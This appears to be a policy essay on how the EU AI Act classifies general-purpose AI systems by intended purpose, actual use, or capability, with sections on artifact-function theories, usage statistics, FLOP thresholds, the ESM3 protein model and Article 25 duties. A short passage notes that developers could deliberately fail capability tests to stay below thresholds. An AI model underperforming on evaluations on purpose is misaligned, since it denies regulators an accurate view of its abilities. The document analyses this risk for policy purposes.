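A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped animals with hearts survive and have offspring, so on the evolutionary, or *etiological*, theory of function, pumping is what hearts are for. *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* (2024) names Ruth Millikan as probably the most influential philosopher of biology to hold this view. The theory allows for malfunction, because a heart that has stopped beating still has the same history and so the same function.

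Beth Preston applied the theory to artifacts in her essay "Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?" (1998), and her later book, *A Philosophy of Material Culture*, also explains function without relying on designers' intentions. Parsons (2019), in *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function*, credits the essay with the clearest presentation of the theory. On this theory, an artifact's proper function is the effect of earlier things of its type that explains why people made more of them.

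The first table forks, for example, had two widely spaced tines and helped with carving and serving, according to *Artifacts and Their Functions* (Eaton, 2020). People found that versions with three and then four tines were better for carrying food to the mouth, so makers copied those. Forks can also whisk eggs and crimp pie crusts, but those uses do not explain why forks are so widely sold.

Eaton rejects theories based on the maker's intentions, arguing that it would take something like magic to put a goal in an inanimate object. This objection is fair against private intentions but weaker against the ICE theory, which relies on plans that people communicate to one another. The better argument for the evolutionary theory is that it lets a thing's function change when customers' reasons for buying it change, whatever the designer told them.

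Preston distinguishes a thing's proper function from its *system function*, which is whatever its capacities contribute to a present activity. *Social Norms in Artefact Use* (Scheele, 2006) adopts her terms and mentions someone who quickly puts a mobile phone on a stack of papers to stop them blowing away. Holding down paper is then a system function of the phone, but nobody would call the phone broken if it were too light for the job. When the deputy head pastes thirty applications into the school's assistant, ranking applicants immediately becomes a system function of the assistant. It is a proper function only if it helps to explain why the provider keeps making the assistant.

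### What a community accepts

Scheele gives users a larger role. Designers usually settle what a thing is for, but only because users accept their authority. If everyone started using the thing differently, its proper function would soon change. The AI Act fits this account quite well, since Article 3(12) is one way for a society to give providers that authority.

For Scheele, proper use needs both a stable pattern of action and social enforcement of that pattern. People routinely stand on chairs, so the pattern exists, but chairs are still not for standing on. The difference affects who can be blamed when something goes wrong. A driver whose car will not start can blame the manufacturer or the mechanic, whereas someone who falls off a swivel chair while changing a light bulb can blame only himself.

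This suggests a test of whether ranking applicants is a proper use of the school's assistant. Suppose the assistant puts the strongest applicant last and the head complains to the provider. If the provider replies that nobody should use a chat assistant for this, and other schools agree, ranking applicants is at most a common use. If the other schools think the provider owes the head a correction, ranking is becoming a proper use.

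On Scheele's account, ranking would not become a function of the assistant if a thousand deputy heads each devised a ranking prompt in private, because people can hardly enforce a norm about a habit they do not know they share. On the evolutionary theory, however, ranking would be a function if the provider kept the assistant on the market mainly because of those thousand subscriptions, even though nobody had ever discussed the practice.

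Scheele also allows identical things to have different proper functions in different groups. This suits a general assistant, which might be a recruitment tool among recruiters and a homework helper among pupils. But group-specific functions are awkward for the Act, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk if any one of its purposes is high-risk. If regulators adopted Scheele's theory, a product could become subject to the high-risk requirements because of a practice accepted only among recruiters, even if everybody else used it for letters and recipes.

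### From the phonograph to the turntable

When Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, he expected people to use it for dictation, talking books for the blind, clocks that announce the time, and recording the last words of the dying. Eaton says that reproducing music was almost an afterthought, and that Edison resisted it when he entered the phonograph business a decade later. But customers wanted music. Over the following decades, manufacturers replaced cylinders with discs, tried hard rubber, shellac and celluloid before settling on vinyl, and tried different motors, arms and pickups. They kept the changes that made the machine better at playing music at home. From then on, phonographs existed in the form they did because they played music.

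Music was not a fully emergent use, since it was on Edison's own list. Disc jockeying is a clearer example. Disc jockeys found that they could play the turntable as a kind of instrument by moving a record by hand, speeding it up, slowing it down or running it backwards. At first this was only something the turntable could do, but it became a typical use once a stable group of people did it regularly. After digital formats drew most listeners away in the 1980s, disc jockeys and audiophiles became the biggest buyers, and Eaton concludes that their uses now keep the machine in production.

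A function can change without the object changing, so a turntable could look the same throughout this history. Eaton makes the same point about the basset hound. Breeders once selected its long ears for trapping scent in a hunt, and they now keep them because people find them cute.

### When the change is complete

How often people put a thing to a new use is a poor guide to whether that use has become proper. Eaton cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten ever held papers together, while three in ten got lost. Most fire extinguishers never put out a fire. A proper use can therefore be very rare, and the example of standing on chairs shows that a very common use may not be proper.

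Use by a stable group is better evidence of function because it excludes one-off improvisations, and it is a reasonable definition of typical use. But a group's habit, such as standing on chairs, does not by itself explain why anyone makes the product.

The most convincing sign that a thing's function has changed is that its maker adapts to the new use. Carmakers once fitted a socket for a cigarette lighter, and drivers began plugging other devices into it. The socket is now mainly a power outlet, and the lighter is typically an optional extra. A carmaker that supplies the socket without the lighter is clearly no longer making it for smokers, even if an old manual calls it a lighter socket.

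One useful test of whether a use is a thing's function is whether the maker would still produce it in the same form if people gave up that use. Factories would go on making chairs if people stopped standing on them, but few would make turntables if disc jockeys and audiophiles stopped using them. On the evolutionary theory, the maker doesn't have to know about the use, as long as the use keeps the thing in production. Article 3(12) of the AI Act, by contrast, counts only uses that the provider specifies in its own materials.

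### First models and things that never work

The evolutionary theory seems to leave the first thing of its kind without a function. The first zip had no ancestors, so no earlier success could explain why anyone made it. Eaton replies that inventors always modify existing things, and that even the phonograph had forerunners. About twenty years before Edison, Leon Scott de Martinville built a machine that recorded sound. But it could not play the sound back, so the phonograph cannot have inherited its playback function from that machine.

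For Preston, proper functions begin with the copies of a successful prototype, and the prototype itself has only system functions. This is consistent, but it is hard to believe that the first zip had no proper function, and the view would be useless to a regulator who must classify a product before its first sale. Millikan's theory offers a better answer, because it lets a new thing derive its function from whatever produced it. The first zip could get its function of joining cloth from the inventor's plan to make something that joins cloth. This brings the designer's aims back into a theory meant to do without them, but that may be acceptable, since a new product has no record of use and aims are all anyone has to go on.

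Another objection is that some things cannot do what they are for. People hang feng shui mirrors to deflect an energy called qi, which no mirror can do, so deflecting qi cannot be the effect that explains why people make more of them. Preston came to think that such *phantom functions* refute the evolutionary theory, while Parsons argues that the theory can account for them. Holm argues in *The Problem of Phantom Functions* that Preston's alternative cannot explain why a thing is supposed to perform its function, and that it conflicts with her account of prototypes.

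A defender of the theory could say that feng shui mirrors reassure their owners and that this real effect explains why the mirrors sell. But the owners would hardly accept that a mirror works if all it does is make them feel better.

The same difficulty arises for the voice software that is no better than chance at detecting dishonest applicants. It may sell because it gives recruiters confidence, and "reassuring recruiters" is not on any list of high-risk uses. However, Annex III describes the relevant use as evaluating candidates, which the software does, even if badly. A rule that names the activity without requiring success avoids most of the problems with phantom functions.

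### What people ask assistants to do

Both kinds of theory require evidence about actual use, and the companies that run the assistants have a lot of it. Anthropic's latest Economic Index report, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), sorts a continuous sample of spring 2026 conversations with the company's chat assistant, Claude, into more than 30 categories by what Claude produced. The figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). About a sixth of conversations produced code or other technical work.

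Claude also labelled each conversation as work, coursework or personal. Personal conversations made up around 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The mix of outputs differed by purpose:

| Type of conversation | Common outputs |
|---|---|
| Work | Documents and reports 20%, explanations 9%, email drafts 7%, analyses and summaries 6% |
| Coursework | Documents and reports 21%, explanations 20%, educational materials 11%, academic papers 6% |
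| Personal | Explanations 25%, recommendations 22%, documents 6% |

OpenAI staff and academic economists published a comparable study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, through the US National Bureau of Economic Research in 2025. It grouped conversations into similarly broad topics, and most fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing.

These categories are almost no help in identifying high-risk uses. The letter about the boiler and a ranked shortlist of teachers could both count as documents produced at work. A graded essay might come under guidance, explanations or educational materials. As Anthropic writes in the report, "What an output is doesn't tell you what it's for". Sorting by subject does not help much either. An earlier breakdown, which Willison quotes, put 7.1% of Claude's use under "Education & Career Development". That heading relates to two of the eight areas in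 Annex III, but all of the use under it could be revising for exams and polishing CVs, neither of which is high-risk.

A Stanford University study comes closer to addressing risk. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes how three outside groups each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This definition is much broader than Annex III. It would include an email cancelling a holiday booking, which is hard to undo but which no legislator would want to subject to a conformity assessment.

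Information about Annex III is lacking mostly because of the questions researchers have chosen to ask. In Anthropic's system, a researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and percentages. A researcher could ask whether the user is evaluating job applicants for an employer. The answers would need careful checking. Anthropic warns that a poorly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

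Anthropic has measured one use that resembles an entry in Annex III. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* reports that 3% of political conversations end in advice or a recommendation. These findings are compatible because most political advice is not about how to vote, but someone who saw only the 3% figure could badly misjudge how often Claude's users ask for voting advice.

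### Whether retraining counts as reproduction

Companies also use this kind of data to change their products. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page says findings about use lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. In remarks that Willison quotes, Anthropic staff describe looking at the topics people bring to Claude, then hiring people to write training data in those fields and generating more of it artificially. They say they do not train on the conversations themselves for this purpose.

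General-purpose AI seems to be developing much as the phonograph did. People use one version for something, the company notices, and it makes the next version better at it. On the evolutionary theory, that can turn a popular use into a proper function. How strong the case is for calling a use a proper function depends on what the company changed.

The clearest example is a feature built for one use. If many employers ranked applicants with an assistant and the provider responded by adding a template for comparing CVs, ranking applicants would explain why the template exists. Whole products can arise this way too. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Science, which combines the tools researchers use most often (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). If scientists value it and Anthropic makes further versions for that reason, research will be a proper function of the product by any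 evolutionary standard.

Training data for a particular field is a slightly weaker case. Suppose a provider saw that many conversations were about recruitment and commissioned a thousand example shortlists to train the next version. That version would rank applicants better partly because employers had used the previous one for ranking. It would be fair to call ranking applicants one of its functions, even if the terms of service prohibited it.

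General feedback hardly supports such a conclusion. If users reward clear and polite answers, the provider may train the next version to be clearer and more polite, which improves both boiler letters and shortlists. The ability to rank applicants is then a by-product, much as a fork made for eating can also whisk eggs, since the provider would have built the same assistant even if no employer had ever used it.

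The evolutionary theory would therefore cover some providers that the Paragraph 12 rule does not. A company could exclude recruitment in all its documents and still train its assistant to be better at recruitment because customers wanted that. Neither test would cover a company that merely tolerated the use. By contrast, a provider that trains its assistant to refuse requests for rankings is selecting against that use.

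To apply this, regulators would need to know why the company commissioned particular data or added a feature, which published usage statistics don't show. Under Article 3(12), those reasons would matter only if they appeared in the technical documentation or other material the provider supplied, and a company quietly improving its system for a prohibited use would be unlikely to write them there.

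### Typical use as a legal test

Legislators could make typical use a legal criterion by classifying an assistant as high-risk once a certain share of its use fell under Annex III. The classification would then depend on what customers do with the assistant, and the provider could not avoid it through careful wording.

A rare use can still do serious harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles who wanted to stop one candidate for mayor and asked Claude for strategic options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent instead of a member of the city council. Such requests are very uncommon, but 0.01% of a hundred million conversations is 10,000. The EU's AI Act does not govern American elections, but a chatbot that gave the same advice before a European election would lack the safeguard in the Commission's example.

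A threshold based on shares would also favor systems whose total use is growing. An assistant might handle 10 million conversations a week, 10,000 of them (0.1%) about ranking job applicants. If total use grows to 100 million and ranking doubles to 20,000, the share falls to 0.02%. The assistant would then be further from the high-risk tier, even though people use it to rank applicants twice as often. A threshold based on an absolute number would avoid this, but it still wouldn't account for how much each applicant stands to lose.

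Timing is also a problem, because the Act requires classification before a product goes on the market. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that AI companies do not know everything their systems can do when they release them, whereas a carmaker knows how fast a new car is (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). This problem is greatest for a new kind of product. When a company replaces the model behind an existing assistant, the same customers mostly carry on with the same tasks, so last month's conversations predict next month's well.

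Finally, the providers hold the usage data. Anthropic writes that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs" and believes that its pilot was the first to let outsiders run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. A provider whose data might place it in the high-risk tier would have a good reason not to examine that data. Even when a company is willing to share, privacy rules limit what outsiders can learn. Anthropic says its analysis tool omits topics with too few users or conversations so that nobody can identify an individual. This safeguard could also hide the rare uses that a regulator would be looking for.

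Usage data would work better as a check on the provider's written purpose than as a replacement for it. The law could require large providers to check a sample of their conversations against a fixed set of questions, one for each Annex III use, and report the results to the AI Office. The sample would have to be large. In Anthropic's election study, 0.01% amounts to at most 25 conversations, and a use one-tenth as common might not show up.

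## Capability as a substitute for purpose

Providers can leave a use out of their documents, and usage data exist only after release. Regulators could avoid both problems by classifying a general-purpose AI system by what it can do. The school's assistant would be high-risk if it could rank job applicants, whatever its provider wrote and even if no one used it that way. The AI Act already classifies general-purpose models by capability, but not the systems that companies build on them.

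### What a part does for the whole

The philosopher Robert Cummins gave the closest counterpart to this idea in his 1975 essay "Functional Analysis". He starts with a system that can do something and asks how its parts make that possible. The circulatory system can carry oxygen round the body partly because the heart can pump, so pumping is the heart's function in that system. Unlike reproduction theories, this account doesn't depend on why hearts exist.

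A thing has the function of doing F within a larger system if it can do F there and this ability is part of a correct explanation of something the larger system can do. Suppose the school's hiring procedure can reduce thirty applications to five interviews because the assistant can rank the applications. Ranking is then the assistant's function in that procedure, even if the assistant's maker forbids this use. Preston's "system functions" are of this kind.

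In Cummins's sense, a thing has a function only as part of a larger system, so his account gives little support to a rule that considers a model's abilities alone. A language model that nobody has built into a larger system has many capacities but no function in hiring. A regulator who followed Cummins would have to examine the organization using the software, such as a school, as well as the software itself.

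His analysis also has trouble with things that do not work. The voice software that is no better than chance cannot detect dishonest applicants, so by his account detecting them is not its function, and a capability test might clear it for the same reason. The test could cover the software if sorting applicants at random counted as a capability, but any program that outputs a number can do that, so the test would then exclude almost nothing.

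### How capability entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 assumed that each AI system had a purpose, although OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, had already been out for ten months. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the assumption to EU product safety law. A synthetic fabric for reinforcing soil, for example, must meet one standard under a road and another in a dam, and its manufacturer can test it for both. The maker of a general-purpose system can't test it for every possible use, because there are too many uses and each may need different data and a different level of accuracy.

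Legislators then tried several solutions in quick succession:

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Draft by the Council, which represents the member states | These systems have no intended purpose and trigger no duties; whoever puts one to a high-risk use becomes its provider |
| May 2022 | Council draft | Most high-risk duties apply if the system may be used in high-risk contexts, unless the provider explicitly excludes all such uses |
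| December 2022 | Council's final position | Some high-risk duties apply, but only once a later act specifies how |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Makers of "foundation models" have duties of their own, whatever the use |

The May 2022 draft is a forerunner of the Paragraph 12 rule. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers could have excluded high-risk uses in their terms, a loophole the Commission now wants to close by requiring consistency across all materials. The final Act contains no such rule. This only weakly supports BSA's argument that the Commission should not introduce one through guidelines, because legislators replaced the whole scheme and may not have objected to that part.

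The definitions changed as well. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) quotes the Council's version, under which the provider had to intend the system to perform "generally applicable functions" such as translation or answering questions. Parliament's version covered systems that could be used in many applications they weren't specifically designed for. OpenAI released ChatGPT days before the Council adopted its position, so only Parliament had time to react to it. The final Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't mention intention.

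### Four ways to recognise a general-purpose system

Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin thought the Council's definition might be broad enough to cover linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a straight line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of European start-ups said their products were general-purpose under that definition and another 13% were not sure. They compared four ways to draw the line more clearly:

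- *Quantity* is the number of distinct tasks a system can do. It depends heavily on who writes the list. An American database of occupations contains 19,500 task statements, but its summary of work activities has only about 300 entries.
- *Performance* is how well the system does those tasks. A simple autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but the result would be useless.
- *Adaptability* is how easily the system takes on new tasks, ideally from a few examples or none. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found prompts that let them use GPT-3 for other things.
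- *Emergence* is the appearance of abilities in larger versions of a system that smaller versions lacked. These abilities are hard to predict, and a system may be general even if nobody has observed any.

Uuk and colleagues suggest that passing an agreed threshold on any one of these four could be enough, although they prefer that regulators consider them all. They also warn that developers could deliberately stay below a threshold. This is a serious weakness of performance tests in particular, because failing a test on purpose is much easier than passing one.

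Boine and Rolnick reject a general capability threshold as a definition because a highly capable system is not always versatile. A chess program can beat every human player and still do only one thing. They give more weight to what people can use a system for, including uses its provider never thought of.

Article 3(63) of the final Act defines a general-purpose model mostly by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a company's presentation of its product has no effect on whether the underlying model is general-purpose, although that presentation can determine a system's intended purpose under Article 3(12).

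### Counting operations

The Act does not define how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a precise list of tasks is not feasible, and use the amount of computation in training as an indicator. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

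Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records a draft figure of 10²². The Commission raised it to 10²³ after deciding that its examples below that level were unrepresentative because they were research models from non-commercial groups. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new figure, and possibly 126 more.

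The indicator can wrongly include or exclude models, and the definition in Article 3(63) takes precedence. If a company uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech, the model exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose.

The Act itself sets a second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model poses *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that can spread through the many products built on the model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate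 models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, for instance with test results. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the European Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as grounds for exemption. Under the draft guidelines on elections, by contrast, a chatbot that refuses to give voting advice can stay out of the high-risk tier. The difference makes sense because a refusal is evidence of what the provider intends, but it may leave the underlying ability intact for anyone who gets round it.

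### A worked estimate

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation of training computation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, the model is trained on. The 6 is there because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it.

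Take Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 8 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *UberWeb* (2026), so the estimate is:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Qwen3-8B's training compute is 17 times the indicator for general-purpose models, and the model generates text, so the Commission would normally treat it as general-purpose. Its compute is about a sixth of the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A model trained on the same amount of text would need roughly 46 billion parameters to reach that threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30%, which makes no difference here but could matter for a model close to a threshold.

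Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). GPT-3 would therefore count as general-purpose today, although this is about a thirtieth of the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

Training computation is easy to estimate, but it does not measure what a model can do. The Commission acknowledges that it is an "imperfect proxy", as its own examples show. A model with 600 million parameters exceeds the general-purpose threshold because it was trained on a huge amount of text, using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and falls below the threshold, though the smaller model is not necessarily more versatile.

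The counting rules also leave a gap for *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The computation used to produce the larger model need not count towards the smaller one's total, so that total may considerably understate the smaller model's capability.

### A protein model outside the rules

ESM3, a family of models from EvolutionaryScale, is a hard case for the Act because it works only with proteins but may be dangerous. A scientist enters part of a protein's sequence or shape, or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Hayes, Rao and colleagues used it to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein (*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, 2024).

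EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* presents the model as a tool for medicine, biology research and clean energy. None of these is an Annex III use, so a research tool built on ESM3 would probably not count as high-risk under a test of intended purpose.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model needs stricter rules because it could help someone develop a biological weapon. The paper divides such an attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. This judgment is subjective and based on the model's documentation, and the paper acknowledges that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. But even a modest chance of such harm would be a reason to assess the model properly.

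The Act gives regulators little basis for requiring this. The largest version of ESM3 has 98.5 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is more compute than the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models requires. However, ESM3 produces proteins, and the indicator also requires a model to produce language, images or video. The Commission also gives models of "physical systems" as an example of models that are normally out of scope.

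The version that anyone can download has only 1.4 billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly attribute the largest model's computation to it. Hayes and colleagues list at most 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for models of that size, less than a thirtieth of the threshold. The version that is easiest to misuse is therefore the furthest from counting as general-purpose.

Article 3(63) itself does not mention language, so a court could decide that predicting shapes, completing sequences and designing new proteins are a wide enough range of tasks. The Act's preamble adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Annex XIII criteria mention biological sequences. But it can designate only models that already qualify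 as general-purpose.

Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. They also mention export controls and an amendment that would let the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general. The amendment would take longest but fits the problem best, because any danger ESM3 poses comes from what it can do with proteins, and it would be no safer if it were less versatile.

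### What measuring an ability can reveal

EvolutionaryScale tried to make the downloadable model safer by removing virus and toxin sequences from its training data. Hayes and colleagues compared it with a model trained with the same amount of computation on unfiltered data. With filtering, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins but hardly changed on other proteins, from 0.46 to 0.45.

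But the filter had much less effect on the models' ability to predict the shapes of viral proteins. Their accuracy score fell from 0.66 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect.

This comparison supports testing capability directly instead of relying on computation, since both models used the same amount. It also shows that a regulator must decide which ability matters, because the filter would seem to work quite well in a test of mutations but barely at all in a test of shapes.

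### The case for capability

The main advantage of a capability test is that a provider cannot change the result by rewriting its marketing material. The regulator doesn't need to establish what the provider intended, decide whether a model described as suitable for "any task" is meant for hiring, or compare the terms of service with the website. A provider can also estimate how much computation training will require before it builds the model, and test for particular abilities before release.

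Regulating by capability also covers harmful uses that nobody would advertise. Boine and Rolnick describe how researchers had a drug-discovery model suggest 40,000 potential chemical weapons. The model's intended purpose was beneficial, so a regulator who looked only at that purpose would have missed this risk. In another of their examples, researchers used a general language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. A general model can thus do the work of a specialised high-risk tool even if nobody designed it to.

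### The case against it

BSA complains that the Paragraph 12 rule is really a capability test. The complaint would be serious if true, because a capability test would put far too many products in the high-risk tier. Almost any good language model can rank job applications. If that ability made a product high-risk, the requirements would apply to the recipe finder and the menu translator as well as to the school's assistant.

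Regulators could reduce this problem by testing the finished product instead of the model inside it. A translation app that accepts only menus cannot rank job applicants, even if its model could. But this would not help with a general assistant, because its customers pay for something that can do many different tasks. Regulators could also attach lighter duties to capability, as the Act does for models. Documentation and safety evaluations make sense whatever a model is used for, but checking that the data represent the applicants for a teaching post makes sense only if the system is used to hire teachers.

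Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Uuk and colleagues note that just adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt can improve a language model's answers. Hayes and colleagues found that further tuning brought out more ability in the larger versions of ESM3. A provider that tests carelessly may therefore miss abilities that customers soon discover, and a provider that wants a low score has a reason to test carelessly.

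The best reply is to have outsiders test the model, with good prompts, tools and additional training. This would make the results much more reliable but would not remove the problem entirely, because the testers could still fail to elicit a capability that the model has. When they do elicit one, the test proves that the model has it. Regulators should therefore trust a capability test more when it puts a model in a stricter category than when it leaves the model out.

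The objection from context is harder to answer because ranking headlines and ranking job applicants require the same ability. Defenders of regulating by capability can reply that some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting, since a single malicious user can cause a disaster. This is a good argument for regulating abilities related to weapons, but it does little to justify regulating the ability to rank texts.

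### Where capability can replace purpose

Regulators should therefore use capability instead of declared purpose to assess dangers such as biological weapons, since no provider will declare a harmful purpose. The Act's rules on systemic risk are a reasonable attempt at this, but they rely too much on the amount of computation used in training and do not cover specialised models such as ESM3.

For the uses in Annex III, capability can supplement purpose but not replace it. These uses are risky because an employer, a bank or an asylum office has power over someone, and no test of the software can detect that power. But capability could determine which uses a provider has to address. If tests showed that an assistant produced plausible rankings of job applicants, its provider would have to either accept hiring as an intended purpose or explicitly exclude it. The Act's new ban on AI-generated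 sexual images already combines purpose and capability in a similar way.

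## Who is responsible when the purpose changes after release

A provider classifies its assistant before release, but a customer can later put it to a new use. Under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk, counts as the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which reproduces the wording in force since July 2026, shows that the rule expressly includes general-purpose systems and applies to "any distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party".

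### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank licenses a general chat assistant for its staff. Without altering the underlying model, the lending department writes a standing instruction telling the assistant to act as a credit analyst, connects it to customers' account records, and has it score each loan applicant from 0 to 100. The bank refuses loans to applicants who score below 40.

Evaluating people's creditworthiness is on the Annex III list. The bank meets every condition of Article 25(1)(c) if the assistant was not already high-risk and its purpose did not include credit scoring. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general assistant. The new purpose triggers the duties even without a technical change to the assistant.

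Before scoring its first real applicant, the bank must now do everything the maker of a dedicated credit-scoring program would have to do, including a conformity assessment. The assistant's maker is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system", but it is still the provider of the assistant its other customers use.

Article 25(2) requires the original maker to cooperate, because a bank can hardly document a model it did not build. Under the 2026 amendment, this cooperation includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. However, the maker has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one.

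A maker that excludes credit scoring in all its materials therefore probably avoids both the high-risk tier and any duty to help a bank that ignores the exclusion. This is fair to the maker but bad for loan applicants, because the bank has to assess the system with less information. Schnurr points out that Article 25(4) requires companies that supply AI for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on information and access, with no exception for suppliers that have excluded the use. It is unclear whether the bank could rely on Article 25(4).

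### Whether the purpose changed at all

Article 25(1)(c) covers customers who change a system's intended purpose, but Article 3(12) defines that purpose by what the provider specifies, which a bank cannot change. The rule makes sense only if a customer can give its own version of a system a new purpose, for example through the bank's standing instruction. It is harder to say what the assistant's purpose was before the bank gave that instruction.

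DLA Piper (2026) sets out the view that the user of a general-purpose system defines its purpose by choosing a specific use. On this view, the bank made the assistant a credit-scoring system, so the bank should take on the provider's duties. This fits the way people use such tools. But if the assistant had no purpose until the bank gave it one, the bank did not modify a purpose, so the view, taken literally, undermines its own case for shifting the duties to the bank.

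On the opposing view, a maker that advertises its assistant for any task, without exclusions, intended it for credit scoring from the start. The bank has used the product as advertised, so the purpose has not changed. The bank is only a deployer, and the maker has been the provider of a high-risk system since release.

Under the Paragraph 12 rule, which of these views applies depends on whether the maker consistently excluded high-risk uses. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* therefore suggests that providers of broadly applicable systems review their sales materials and terms of use. The table shows what the rule would mean for the bank.

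| What the maker's materials say | Provider of the loan-scoring system | Does the maker have to help the bank under Article 25(2)? |
|---|---|---|
| "For any task", with no exclusions | The maker | The question does not arise, because the maker has the provider's duties itself |
| "For drafting and translating letters", with nothing about high-risk changes | The bank | Yes |
| "For any task except high-risk uses such as credit scoring", in all materials | The bank | Probably not |

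In the first row, the bank becomes the assistant's provider under Article 25(1)(b) if it makes a *substantial modification*, even if the assistant was high-risk from the start. Connecting the assistant to account records might be such a modification. The maker would still have sold a high-risk system without meeting the requirements.

BSA's appeal to Article 25 cannot settle the dispute over paragraph 12, because the article does not specify whether a use the maker never excluded counts as a change of purpose.

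Official guidance could help. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. Schnurr wrote in June 2026 that the AI Office was working on both subjects, but the Commission does not seem to have published either set by early December.

### When everyday use becomes a new purpose

Unlike the bank, many organisations drift into high-risk uses without deciding to. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Its recruiters still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills and degrees. At a university, teachers have the assistant write exam questions and model answers, and then they grade students' work by hand against those answers.

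Schnurr finds it unclear whether either organisation has changed the assistant's purpose, and warns that a low threshold for such a change could turn many deployers into providers. The paper belongs to a research series that had support or input from Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer. But the worry is reasonable, since no company can carry out a conformity assessment every time an employee types a request.

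However, the school's thirty applicants could lose as much from the deputy head's improvised ranking as from a purpose-built tool. A sensible test would be whether the organisation has adopted the use, through a shared template, an instruction to staff or a habit that managers tolerate. A single breach of the school's policy would not count.

A school that ranked applicants with an assistant whose maker has excluded that use could hardly complete a conformity assessment, so Article 25 would in effect ban schools from doing this. That seems acceptable if the school can buy a recruitment product that meets the requirements.

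### A parent who ranks nannies

Private individuals are harder to classify. Suppose a parent pastes twelve nannies' CVs into a chat assistant and asks whom to hire. Selecting people for jobs is a high-risk use, but the parent is not a deployer if hiring a nanny counts as a personal, non-professional activity.

Article 25 also covers any "other third-party", so a literal reading could require a parent to write technical documentation before using a chatbot to help hire a nanny. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this. The article's title refers to the "AI value chain", which suggests that it applies to businesses that supply or use AI professionally. The parent also doesn't fit the Act's usual definition of a provider.

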